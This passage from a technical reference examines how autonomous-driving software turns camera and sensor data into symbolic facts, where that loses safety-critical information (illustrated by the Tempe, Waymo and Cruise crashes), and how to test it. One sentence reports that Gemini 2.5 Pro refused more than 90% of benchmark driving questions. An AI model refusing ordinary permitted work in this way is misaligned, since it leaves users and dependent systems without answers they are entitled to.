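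*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models estimate distance and direction as numbers. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters, a limit set with speed and running cost in mind. On the STRIDE-QA benchmark, an answer counts as correct if the distance is within 25% and the heading within 10 degrees of the true values.

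| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 11.7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 9.5% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 8.9% |

The last two models are specialised for driving. The distance tolerance is also generous. For the person 18 m ahead, any answer from 13.5 to 22.5 m would be accepted. The car needs 13.3 m to stop, so an accepted answer could imply a margin of anywhere from 20 cm to 9.2 m.

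Low accuracy would do less harm if the model's uncertainty showed which answers to discard, but for Qwen3.5-9B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 53 percentage points. An uncertainty score designed for VLMs separated right answers from wrong ones 51.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The cost-based thresholds described earlier are useless when uncertainty estimates are this unreliable.

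Bad visibility can make this overconfidence worse. On questions drawn from nuScenes, artificial glare cut the same model's accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, while the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 to 63.4 points. Adding the gap to the accuracy suggests that the model's average confidence stayed at about 92%.

Training on driving data improves distance estimates. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) describes a model that reduced the typical error on one benchmark by 40.9%, from 13.17 to 7.78 (presumably metres). Its developers credit objects of familiar scale, such as lane dashes and the spacing of parked cars and streetlights, rather than precise geometry. Such estimates are probably less reliable on an unmarked road with nothing parked along it.

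Older models did badly on changes over time. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), they scored between 0.08 and 0.33 on direction and between 0.07 and 0.25 on detecting acceleration. People averaged 62.5% on the whole benchmark, so some of the questions must have been hard to answer from the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to answer more than 90% of the time. In a car, a refusal would leave the rule engine with no facts, just as an empty road would.

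### Leaving the geometry to other sensors

The system in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* uses the VLM only for what cameras are good at. Four perception programs each report a list of objects. One uses lidar, one radar, one the cameras, and one both lidar and cameras. A deterministic program merges the lists. It converts positions to a common frame, matches the lidar objects with those from the combined program, attaches the radar readings, and then projects the 3D boxes into the camera images to find the matching 2D boxes. It gives lidar the most weight for position and radar the most for velocity, and it chooses the class by weighted vote.

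The VLM adds a short description of appearance and risks, which must not include any object or number missing from the merged list. Each entry in the list also records its sources. In one example, the camera detects a van and the lidar detects an SUV. The merged entry lists the object as a van but keeps both detections, so an engineer can trace the decision.

On nuScenes, merging the reports reduced duplicate objects from 25% to 0.7%. It resolved 91.7% of the conflicts between sensors, whereas pipelines that left this to a language model resolved at most 4.1%. Those pipelines also added 0.9 to 1.6 nonexistent objects per scene, compared with 0.1 for merging. The researchers rebuilt the competing pipelines themselves. However, pooling all the reports without merging them found 92.5% of the real objects, while the merged list contained only 89.2%. The pooled list might be safer for a rule that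 brakes for pedestrians because it misses fewer real objects.

If a 2D camera box matches no 3D object, the program adds it to the object list only when another estimate supplies a position. Otherwise, the program keeps the box as a note about the image, so a pedestrian whom only the camera detects could be left off the list.

A language model then answers questions from the merged list and checks its draft answers against the same list, so the check can't reveal a pedestrian missing from it. Without the check, the share of answers consistent with the list fell from 92.3% to 87.3%, but the answers' correctness hardly changed.

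Three older VLMs that answered directly from images got 30 to 40% of the questions right, while text-only models given the merged list got 55 to 78%. The VLMs took 3.5 to 4.7 seconds per answer, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 35 to 47 m. Newer models have probably narrowed the accuracy gap, but a four-second delay is too long for emergency braking.

### Learning to state a planner's reasons

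In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) obtain their training facts from rule-based planners. They run three of these in simulation, including PDM-Closed, and record from each one which constraints apply and which paths it considers, rejects and selects. Software rewrites each record as text in four parts (scene, constraint, candidates, decision). The model, Qwen3.5-4B, learns to produce this text from camera images and then to output the path.

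The training data contain 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios, and each scenario type uses the planner that handles it best. With three cameras, the text reduced the average path error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 m and the share of paths that missed the target by too much from 8.30% to 6.40%. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 m. A shorter version of the text gave almost the same improvement, so most of the benefit came from naming the active constraint and the chosen manoeuvre.

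Gao and colleagues call the reasoning faithful "by construction", which is true of the training examples, where the same computation produces the text and the path. After training, though, the model generates both itself, and nothing ensures that the obstacles it names are real or that the path follows its stated decision. The reported measures only compare the model's path with the planner's in an open-loop test, so they don't show how often the stated facts are correct.

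### Choosing which facts to send

In a third design, several cars pool their facts, because one car may see a pedestrian whom a lorry hides from another. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication* (Saz, Xu and Fekri, 2026) connects the cars to a roadside computer with 152 rules from the California Driver Handbook. The radio link has limited capacity, so in most tests each car could send only 25 facts at a time. The computer combines the facts, derives warnings and sends each car a selection, which a language model uses to pick an action.

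Each car prioritizes the facts that most reduce uncertainty about the rules. If a rule holds with probability c, its uncertainty is c × (1 - c), which is highest at c = 0.5. A fact that moves c from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09, whereas a fact about a parked car on another street may not change it at all.

In ten simulated scenarios, this selection led to no collisions, while random selection led to 22 (the total from the paper's results table; its introduction gives 16). Random selection is a weak baseline, and a fixed list that always put pedestrians and closing speeds first would have been a harder test of the method.

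According to the logs, missing facts caused every collision. In one scenario, the computer needed an object's distance and closing speed together, but the random selection didn't deliver both in time. In another, only one of two cars on a collision course got the warning. The next warning came with less than half a second left, which is shorter than the interval between decisions.

Saz and colleagues deliberately kept perception errors out of these tests by generating the scene descriptions separately from any detector or VLM. The tests gave the cars no false facts, so the crashes resulted from missing ones. A VLM that scores 62 out of 100 on relative motion would both omit true facts and supply false ones.

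## What information does the mapping lose, and when is the loss dangerous?

In the tests by Saz and colleagues, cars crashed because a fact never reached them. A car can also crash when every fact is true and arrives on time, if a scene where it should brake produces the same facts as one where it should swerve. Mapping different scenes to the same set of facts is called aliasing. Every symbolic mapping aliases some scenes, because a street can be in far more states than a vocabulary can describe, but this is usually harmless.

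### The shared-action test

Let x be a scene, f(x) the set of facts that the mapping produces from it, and A(x) the set of acceptable actions in it, meaning those that endanger nobody. A planner that sees only the facts has to choose the same action in all scenes with the same facts. It can be safe in every scene only if this condition holds:

```
for every set of facts s:
    all scenes x with f(x) = s share at least one action in A(x)
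```

If the condition holds, a safe planner also exists, since it can pick a shared action for each set of facts.

The same test applies to perception errors. If a detector can miss a motorcycle, an occupied lane and an empty one can produce the same facts, so the planner needs an action that is safe in both cases, such as keeping the car in its current lane.

Suppose the car is driving at 10 m/s and a child is standing in the middle of its lane. The mapping asserts `near(17)` whether the child is 12 m or 19 m away, because both distances are below the 20 m threshold. With the reaction time and braking used in earlier sections, the car needs 13.3 m to stop. It would stop 5.7 m short of a child at 19 m, but it would hit a child at 12 m at 4 m/s (14 km/h).

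Swerving could save the closer child. To clear a child half a metre wide, the car has to move 1.15 m to the left. If it can accelerate sideways at 6 m/s², this takes 0.62 seconds, which is just within the 0.7 seconds it has left after reacting. It then needs the same time and distance again to stop moving left, which puts it about 1.45 m into the next lane.

| Child's distance | Left lane | Result of braking | Result of swerving left |
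|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | empty | hits the child at 4 m/s | avoids the child |
| 19 m | empty | stops 5.7 m short | avoids the child |
| 19 m | motorcycle alongside | stops 5.7 m short | hits the motorcycle |

The facts `child(17)`, `in_lane(17)` and `near(17)` alone describe all three rows, and neither action works in all of them. Adding `occupied(left_lane)` distinguishes the scene with the motorcycle from the other two, where swerving is safe. The car could then avoid both children without a more precise distance. It would sometimes swerve when it could have stopped, and if the engineers consider that unacceptable, the mapping also needs a more precise distance. The danger of losing one measurement therefore depends on which other facts the mapping keeps.

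Comparing scenes two at a time isn't enough to show that the lost information is harmless. Suppose three scenes produce the same facts. The car can safely brake or go left in the first, go left or right in the second, and brake or go right in the third. Any two of these scenes share a safe action, but no action is safe in all three.

A single rare scene can make a mapping fail this test. If the child is too close for the car to stop in time in 2% of the scenes that produce these facts, and the left lane is often occupied, always braking may still be the best policy. The car will then hit the child in those 2% of scenes, a risk an engineer might accept for a plastic bag but hardly for a child.

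### Why later reasoning can't recover the detail

A rule engine g calculates its conclusions from the facts. If the mapping f produces the same facts for two scenes x and y, then g(f(x)) = g(f(y)), however many rules g contains. Replacing the rules with a large language model or a probabilistic solver doesn't change this. A model might estimate that a "near" child is usually about 15 m away, but it would make the same estimate whether the child was at 12 m or 19 m. By the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, no processing of a message can increase the information it contains about its source.

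If the planner stores when each fact became true, it can sometimes work out the distance. Suppose `near(17)` became true at 20 m, 0.8 seconds ago, and the car has been driving at 10 m/s towards a child who is standing still. The child is now 12 m away. But if the child has just stepped out from behind a parked van, there is no history to use, and `near(17)` becomes true at that moment whether the child is 12 m or 19 m away.

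### When the loss is harmless

Dropping a lorry's colour seldom matters, because the same actions are acceptable whatever the colour. Fire engines are an exception, but their lights and sirens identify them more reliably than their colour does. Rounding a distance of 80.4 m to 80 m is also safe in most traffic.

The same distance label can be harmless at one speed and dangerous at another. *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* defines "near" as 10 to 16 m. A car can stop in time from anywhere in this range at 5 m/s and from nowhere in it at 20 m/s, so at these speeds the label hides nothing that affects whether braking will work. The exact distance matters for this only when the stopping distance is also between 10 and 16 m, which happens at 8.4 to 11.2 m/s (about 30 to 40 km/h), normal speeds on residential streets.

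A review of the vocabulary must therefore cover every speed at which the car may drive. It must also cover each rule, because a label too coarse for braking may be good enough for switching on the headlights.

### Restoring safety by acting earlier

If no shared action exists when the child appears, there may have been one a few seconds before. A car approaching a row of parked vans can't tell whether a child is behind one of them, but slowing down is acceptable in both cases. The highest safe speed v depends on the distance d at which a child could first appear:

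```
0.5 × v + v² / 12 = d
```

The first term is the distance covered during the reaction time, and the second is the braking distance at 6 m/s².

| A child could first appear at | Highest safe speed | Time to drive 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3 m | 10.0 m/s | 30 s |
| 12 m | 9.4 m/s | 32 s |
| 8 m | 7.2 m/s | 41 s |
| 5 m | 5.3 m/s | 57 s |

Driving slowly enough to stop for a child who might appear 12 m ahead adds two seconds to the trip down a 300 m street. If the child might appear 5 m ahead, the trip takes almost twice as long. The mapping also has to assert a fact about the vans, or the hidden space behind them, early enough for the car to slow down.

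Taken to the extreme, this approach makes the test meaningless, because a car that never moves is safe under almost any vocabulary. A(x) should therefore exclude needless stops. Too much caution can also cause deadlocks at intersections, as it did with the Waterloo planner.

### The Tempe crash

Before a collision in Tempe, Arizona, an automated vehicle's sensors detected a pedestrian in time, but its software repeatedly discarded the record of her movement (US National Transportation Safety Board, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

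At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and had street lighting. A Volvo SUV approached in the right lane at about 45 mph (20 m/s). Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted it with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise.

The system put each detected object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then used the class to help predict the object's path. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and could predict the same for a bicycle. It treated an "other" object as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict from measured speed that such a person would cross, but only if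 it kept detecting the person and classifying them as a pedestrian.

The system also used the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, to make predictions. Whenever the object's class changed, the system stopped using that history and started again. The table gives the main entries from the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Car's response |
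|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | none | first detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static | none |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static | none |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the left lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between static and along the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static | none |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
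| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer past on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | operator takes the steering wheel |

The car had begun to slow slightly before the emergency, but only because its route included a right turn ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact, which killed the woman.

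For much of this time, the system's description of her also fitted a vehicle driving along the left lane. The car could acceptably pass such a vehicle at 45 mph, but not keep that speed towards someone walking into its lane. At other times the system described her as a static object beside the car's path, which was equally misleading. This description even affected the plan, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer around her on the right. She was walking from the car's left to its right, so the plan led towards the space she was about to enter.

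The system didn't need a correct class label to tell where the object was going, because the object's successive positions showed this. Keeping the position history when the class changed would have preserved that information, and Uber made this change after the crash. The change might not have been enough, though, because the system had a short history again at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, and both times it still predicted movement along the lane, using the goal it had assigned to the class. The same fault occurs in the earlier example of the person with a bicycle, where the mapping replaced the measured heading with "moves along the road".

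The car had enough room to stop when it was 243 feet (74 m) away, 3.9 seconds before impact. From 20 m/s, with the reaction time and braking used above, it needed 43 m. A correct prediction as late as about 2.3 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough. By then the object's class had already changed several times, which was itself a warning. When the class of an object near the lane keeps changing, easing off the accelerator would be acceptable in most scenes.

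At 1.2 seconds, the system's emergency procedure prevented it from braking hard. The system defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² per second. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

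After the delay, the system was designed to apply its maximum permitted braking only if this would prevent the collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe. Its deceleration was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. According to the Tempe police, the SUV could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and one second at that rate would have roughly halved its speed. Uber later allowed its system to use maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

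The SUV came with Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and bicyclists and avoid or soften collisions at up to 43 mph. Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, which left the operator as the main protection in an emergency. She looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes and looked back at the road only about a second before the impact.

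The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also blames Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works). It traces these three failings to a poor safety culture. The other factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

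The findings list the system's failure to classify the pedestrian and predict her path as a limitation whose risk Uber hadn't managed. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, so the mapping was only one of several things that had to fail.

### Direction: a pickup that didn't point where it was going

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck in the middle turn lane was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right. The first car approached from behind in that lane, and its front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later the second car hit the pickup. Both contacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

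The error involved direction. According to the filing, the software could predict the wrong motion for a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the vehicle towing it. The filing contains no explanation of how the software made this prediction, but assuming that vehicles move in the direction they point could cause such an error. If a vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s with its body turned 15 degrees away from its direction of travel, this assumption puts it 5.2 m too far to one side after two seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. The vocabulary needs separate predicates for the direction a vehicle points and the direction it moves, because a single slot for direction can't represent the difference.

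The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo had updated all of them by 12 January 2024. Two cars made the same mistake within minutes, which also shows how a shared mapping affects a whole fleet. Every car with the same software is likely to misread an oddly towed vehicle in the same way, whereas one human driver's misreading is little evidence that the next driver will repeat it.

### Shape and type of collision: two Cruise crashes

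In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a hinge, at about 10 mph. According to Cruise, the car had detected both sections before the rear one blocked its view of the front one. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the hidden front section, and the car braked too late when the bus stopped. Cruise updated the software on 300 vehicles.

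Here the missing information was about shape and motion. A box with one heading and speed describes a rigid bus well enough, but the two sections of an articulated bus can point in different directions. The car could also see the surface it was about to hit directly. Keeping a hidden object on the list is usually safer, but its predicted position shouldn't override the measured position of a visible surface.

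On 2 October 2023, a car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She was severely injured. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and its recall report attributes the attempt to pull over to software that had classified the impact as a side collision, after which the car was supposed to leave the traffic lane.

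Pulling over is a sensible rule after a scrape along the door, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it is a terrible rule when somebody is under the car. Staying put was acceptable in both situations, although it would block traffic until someone could check. By the shared-action test, the car therefore had a safe response even without knowing the type of collision. The classification error became dangerous because the rule required the car to move without first establishing that nobody was underneath.

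### Lane status: when a closed lane looks empty

A closed freeway lane can look like the best one on the road because it has markings, is on the map, and contains little traffic. If the vocabulary has no predicate for closure, or the mapping fails to assert it, the rule system receives the same facts as it would for an open lane with plenty of room.

Waymo recalled its robotaxis twice in 2026 for driving into places they should have avoided. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the first problem, driving into closed construction zones, to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. If the car doesn't recognise the closure, the mapping lacks a fact that a richer vocabulary would supply. If the car recognises the closure but enters anyway to avoid another hazard, a richer vocabulary wouldn't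 help, because the fact is already there and the priorities are wrong.

The June recall affected 3,871 vehicles, according to the notice *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo began updating the software that month, but the problem returned in the autumn. Citing the November filing, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Each of the two November recalls appears to cover all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet.

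Waymo's immediate remedy was to stop driving on freeways. This is a large-scale version of the cautious shared action. If the car can't reliably distinguish a closed lane from an open one, staying off the freeway is safe in both cases, but passengers lose the faster route. California's regulator had already banned the cars from the state's freeways. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

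### Role: police officers and school buses

The other November recall concerned people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

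The error was in the officer's role, specifically how long it lasted. If the mapping bases `directing_traffic(X)` only on what the camera currently sees, the instruction is lost when the officer disappears behind a van, and the rule system treats the junction as an ordinary one. The car has to remember the officer's instruction as well as their position. The instruction should end only when there is a new signal or clear evidence that the officer has stopped directing traffic.

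A police car can also have a special role. Officers in California sometimes hold back freeway traffic by driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on. Hogan (2026), in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, explains that this rolling roadblock creates a gap in which crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. A Waymo car caught behind one tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Described only by position and speed, the police car is a slow vehicle with space beside it, which is often reasonable to overtake. Overtaking is unacceptable here because the officers are driving slowly to hold traffic back.

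A car can have the right fact and still take the wrong action. Some Waymo cars moved off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to the company's explanation, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the software was designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a stopped school bus, the software could determine that the car was in the bus's way and should drive on.

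Grouping school buses with other priority vehicles makes sense for a rule about getting out of the way. But a car must stop for a stopped school bus with flashing lights, so the special rule has to override the general one. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists 12 citations for passing stopped school buses between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. According to Claims Journal, the US road safety regulator later opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

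### Learned systems discard information too

All of these companies used software that mixed learned components with hand-written rules, and it's often unclear from the public accounts which part made the mistake. In Tempe, the one-second suppression of braking and the limits on deceleration were explicit design choices, whereas Waymo's cars rely largely on a learned model. The cases show what happens when software puts a scene into the wrong category or attaches the wrong action to a category, but they aren't evidence that rules drive worse than neural networks.

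They also don't provide rates. Eleven closed-lane incidents mean little without the number of closures that Waymo cars handled correctly. There is also no baseline for comparison, because no company operates a similar fleet that drives only on stated facts.

The shared-action test also applies when f is a neural network and f(x) is a list of learned numbers. Two scenes with identical numbers lead to the same action. Exact matches are rare, but the same problem arises when the numbers are similar enough that the rest of the network produces nearly the same path for both scenes. If one scene requires a stop and the other doesn't, the car will get one of them wrong.

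Training can cause such a loss. A network usually learns by reducing its average error over many examples. If rolling roadblocks occur in one example in a million, ignoring the police car's unusual movement adds almost nothing to that error. A network trained on many rolling roadblocks might learn the right response.

However, omissions are harder to find in 256 learned numbers than in a list of ten classes. Anyone can read the list to see whether it includes wheelchairs. To find omissions in the learned numbers, engineers have to test pairs of scenes that need different actions and check whether the numbers differ enough.

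## How can the mapping be tested and made safer?

Engineers can prove things about written rules that nobody can yet prove about a large neural network. Take a rule that allows a lane change only if `-occupied(left_lane)` is on the list of facts. A solver can go through every combination of facts and confirm that the car never changes lane without that one. The proof covers the step from facts to action but not the step from the street to the facts, so its result is conditional:

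```
if the facts are true, then the action is safe
```

Suppose that in one of every 10,000 lane changes, the fact stating that the target lane is free is false. A fleet that changes lanes a million times a day then moves into an occupied lane 100 times a day, and each of those lane changes complies with the proof. Making the car safer therefore means making false facts rarer or limiting the harm they do.

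### Facts that can't all be true

The easiest safeguard is to look for contradictions, as the Waterloo planner does with its 63 rules for checking the scene description. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often detectors produce contradictory labels. It used 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which every box carries some of 41 labels for agents, actions and locations. The paper sets 243 logical requirements for these labels. Most of them (214) forbid a pair of labels from appearing together, such as red and green for the same traffic light. Others require a label: every box needs an agent, and anything that is crossing must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The requirements allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label sets.

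The requirements describe what is possible, not what is legal. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. If they had included it, a program that repairs contradictions might remove a jaywalker's `crossing` label.

For each of six detectors, more than 90% of predictions violated at least one requirement, whatever the score threshold. Many of these violations are probably missing labels, because a box with no label above the threshold violates exactly two requirements, and the typical prediction violated about two. But all six detectors also labelled some traffic lights as both red and green at once.

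Penalising violations of the requirements during training often improved accuracy but hardly reduced the number of violations. Repairing the labels afterwards removes every violation and takes about a millisecond. However, a repair that changed as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate. Giunchiglia and colleagues avoided this loss by making the repair less likely to change labels that the detector usually gets right. The best detector broke the requirements in at least 92% of its predictions and scored 30.78 out of 100 for accuracy. With both the training penalty and the repair, it broke none and scored 31.81.

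Removing all the contradictions therefore made the facts only slightly more accurate. The requirements can't determine whether a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement or crossing the car's lane, because both descriptions are consistent. A repair can also select the more dangerous option. If a light scores 0.55 for red and 0.60 for green, and the detector is equally accurate on both labels, the repair deletes red. The cost-based threshold described earlier would keep red.

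Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, had language models write such requirements as formulas, given a plain-English description and a list of labels. Software then compared the label sets each formula allowed with those the experts' formula allowed. The strongest model in the final test, gpt-oss-120b, matched the experts exactly on 16 of 18 tasks, but not on ROAD-R, where its formula allowed 3% more label sets in total yet excluded some that the experts allowed. Two smaller models produced no usable formula for ROAD-R.

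Wrongly excluding a set is the more serious error, because the predictor in this test then gives that set zero probability. If a formula excludes pedestrians in cycle lanes, the predictor can never report one, however clear the image. With the generated formula, the F1 score on ROAD-R fell from 0.31 to 0.22. The formula may not have caused the drop, since the score also fell by 0.07 to 0.09 on three other tasks where the formulas were equivalent to the experts'. All the language models in the study had open weights, and the newer closed models that wrote correct programs for Kohaut and colleagues might do better.

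### A brake that ignores the class

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds a separate lidar check that brakes for solid objects without needing to identify them. For each vertical column of laser returns, the program starts at the lowest point, which it assumes is on the road, and works upwards. Where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees, it marks that point and everything above it as an obstacle. If the neural detector has reported nothing there and the car could hit the obstacle before stopping, the check overrides the planner and brakes.

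Because the geometry is simple, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. From the guaranteed detection distance D, the maximum braking a and the computing delay L, they derive a speed limit:

```
v = √((a × L)² + 2 × a × D) - a × L
```

Below this speed, the car always stops in time for a stationary obstacle that the neural detector has missed. In the paper's example, the limit is 17.7 m/s for the rear of a car 0.75 m tall, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. These values imply that D is only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. With the 0.5-second reaction time and 6 m/s² braking used throughout this reference, the limit drops to 13.2 m/s.

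The researchers also tested the detection program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison matched 7,402 with the program's detections. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the program had missed none of them. In 153 cases the human-drawn box was too large or in the wrong place, and in ten the program had split one vehicle into two boxes. This is good evidence for clear weather, although many of the obstacles are the same objects in successive frames, so there were fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

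The proof requires every laser pulse that hits a solid surface to return a usable signal. Very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this, and so can rain, smoke and fog. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 75 m falls to 7.5 m or 75 cm. With a range of 7.5 m, the safe speed is about 7 m/s. The car therefore also needs a reliable measurement of visibility, which the check doesn't provide.

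A red light, an officer's signal and an unblocked closed lane involve no solid object in the car's path, so the check can't detect those errors. The guarantee also excludes anything moving towards the car or across its path, such as the person with the bicycle. The check does estimate where moving objects could go, so it may well brake for that person, but the proof doesn't promise that it will brake in time. (The Tempe crash falls outside the guarantee for the same reason, although changing class labels wouldn't have affected a check that ignores them.)

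Such a check can also stop the car needlessly. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) simulated an undetected obstacle in the next lane, close to the car's lane. With the original check, the car completed the route in one run out of ten. They then let the check use lane markings from the neural network, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. With this change, the car completed seven runs out of ten. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a check and in none with either version of it.

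The safety proof for the new version assumes that the lane markings are correct. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car with wrong lane markings is unsafe anyway, just like a car with broken brakes. Their argument is fair, but relying on the markings adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane error causes a crash 30% of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90% of the time, and a lane error makes the new check fail half the time. By the paper's formulas, a double failure then causes a crash 93% of the time without a check, 30% with the original check and about 62% with the new one. Double failures may not be rare, since in the test both outputs come from one neural network using the same sensors.

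### How wrong can a measurement be?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that puts a limit on errors without requiring any knowledge of how the detector works. Engineers run the detector on labelled examples that it didn't see in training, record the errors and sort them by size. For a 95% guarantee with n examples:

```
k     = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up
limit = the k-th smallest error
```

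With 99 distance measurements, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 1.2 m, the interval for a person measured at 18 m is 16.8 to 19.2 m. A car that needs 13.3 m to stop has enough room at any distance in that interval. If the measured distance is 14 m, the true distance could be 12.8 m, so the mapping shouldn't assert that the car can stop.

The method also works for classes. Suppose the correct class scored at least 0.25 in 95 of the 99 examples. The mapping then keeps every class that scores 0.25 or more, which for object 17 means both bicycle (0.62) and pedestrian (0.30). The rule system must then select an action that is acceptable whichever class is correct.

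The guarantee holds if new measurements resemble the calibration examples, or more exactly, if every ordering of the old and new errors is equally likely. A detector calibrated in sunshine has no guarantee in fog, and 99 frames of the same cyclist don't count as 99 separate examples. The 95% is an average over all cases, so the guarantee can still hold if 4% of road users are people pushing bicycles and the interval is wrong for every one of them. At ten frames per second, a 5% error rate means one wrong interval every two seconds on average. A 99.9% guarantee would be more useful, but it needs at least 999 examples. Even then, the method can't provide an interval for a person the detector missed.

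A perception contract connects such error limits to a proof about the car's behaviour. For each true state of the car and its surroundings, it specifies a set of outputs that the perception software may produce. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) explains that this set must include the software's actual outputs in at least part of the environment. The set must also be small enough for engineers to prove that the car stays safe whichever of those outputs it receives.

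For example, a car 1.8 m wide can drift 0.85 m from the centre of a 3.5 m lane before it crosses a line. Suppose the contract limits the error in its measured position to 0.2 m. The controller starts steering back at a measured offset of 0.3 m, and the car drifts at most another 0.1 m before it responds, so its true offset never exceeds 0.6 m. If glare increases the error to 0.5 m, the offset can reach 0.9 m and the car can leave its lane. The proof is still valid, but it no longer applies because the perception software's error exceeds the contract's limit.

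Researchers have built contracts from recorded data and used them to prove that a camera-guided car stays in its lane. These contracts are indexed by the car's true position, but a car on the road has only its measured position. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the mapping by learning how large the error could be for each measured value, so the controller can leave a larger margin while driving.

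### Monitors that run while the car drives

Contracts and conformal limits can fail without warning, so a car also needs runtime monitors, programs that detect problems during the drive. One such monitor is the lidar check, which compares the neural detector's output with the measured geometry and can trigger braking. Bansal and colleagues' 2026 version can also send a missed obstacle's location to the planner and request a new path. The car follows the new path only if that path passes the safety check, and otherwise brakes. In a separate simulation, this let the car complete 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. Replanning worked only when the planner started changing lanes before the car reached the zone where the check would brake.

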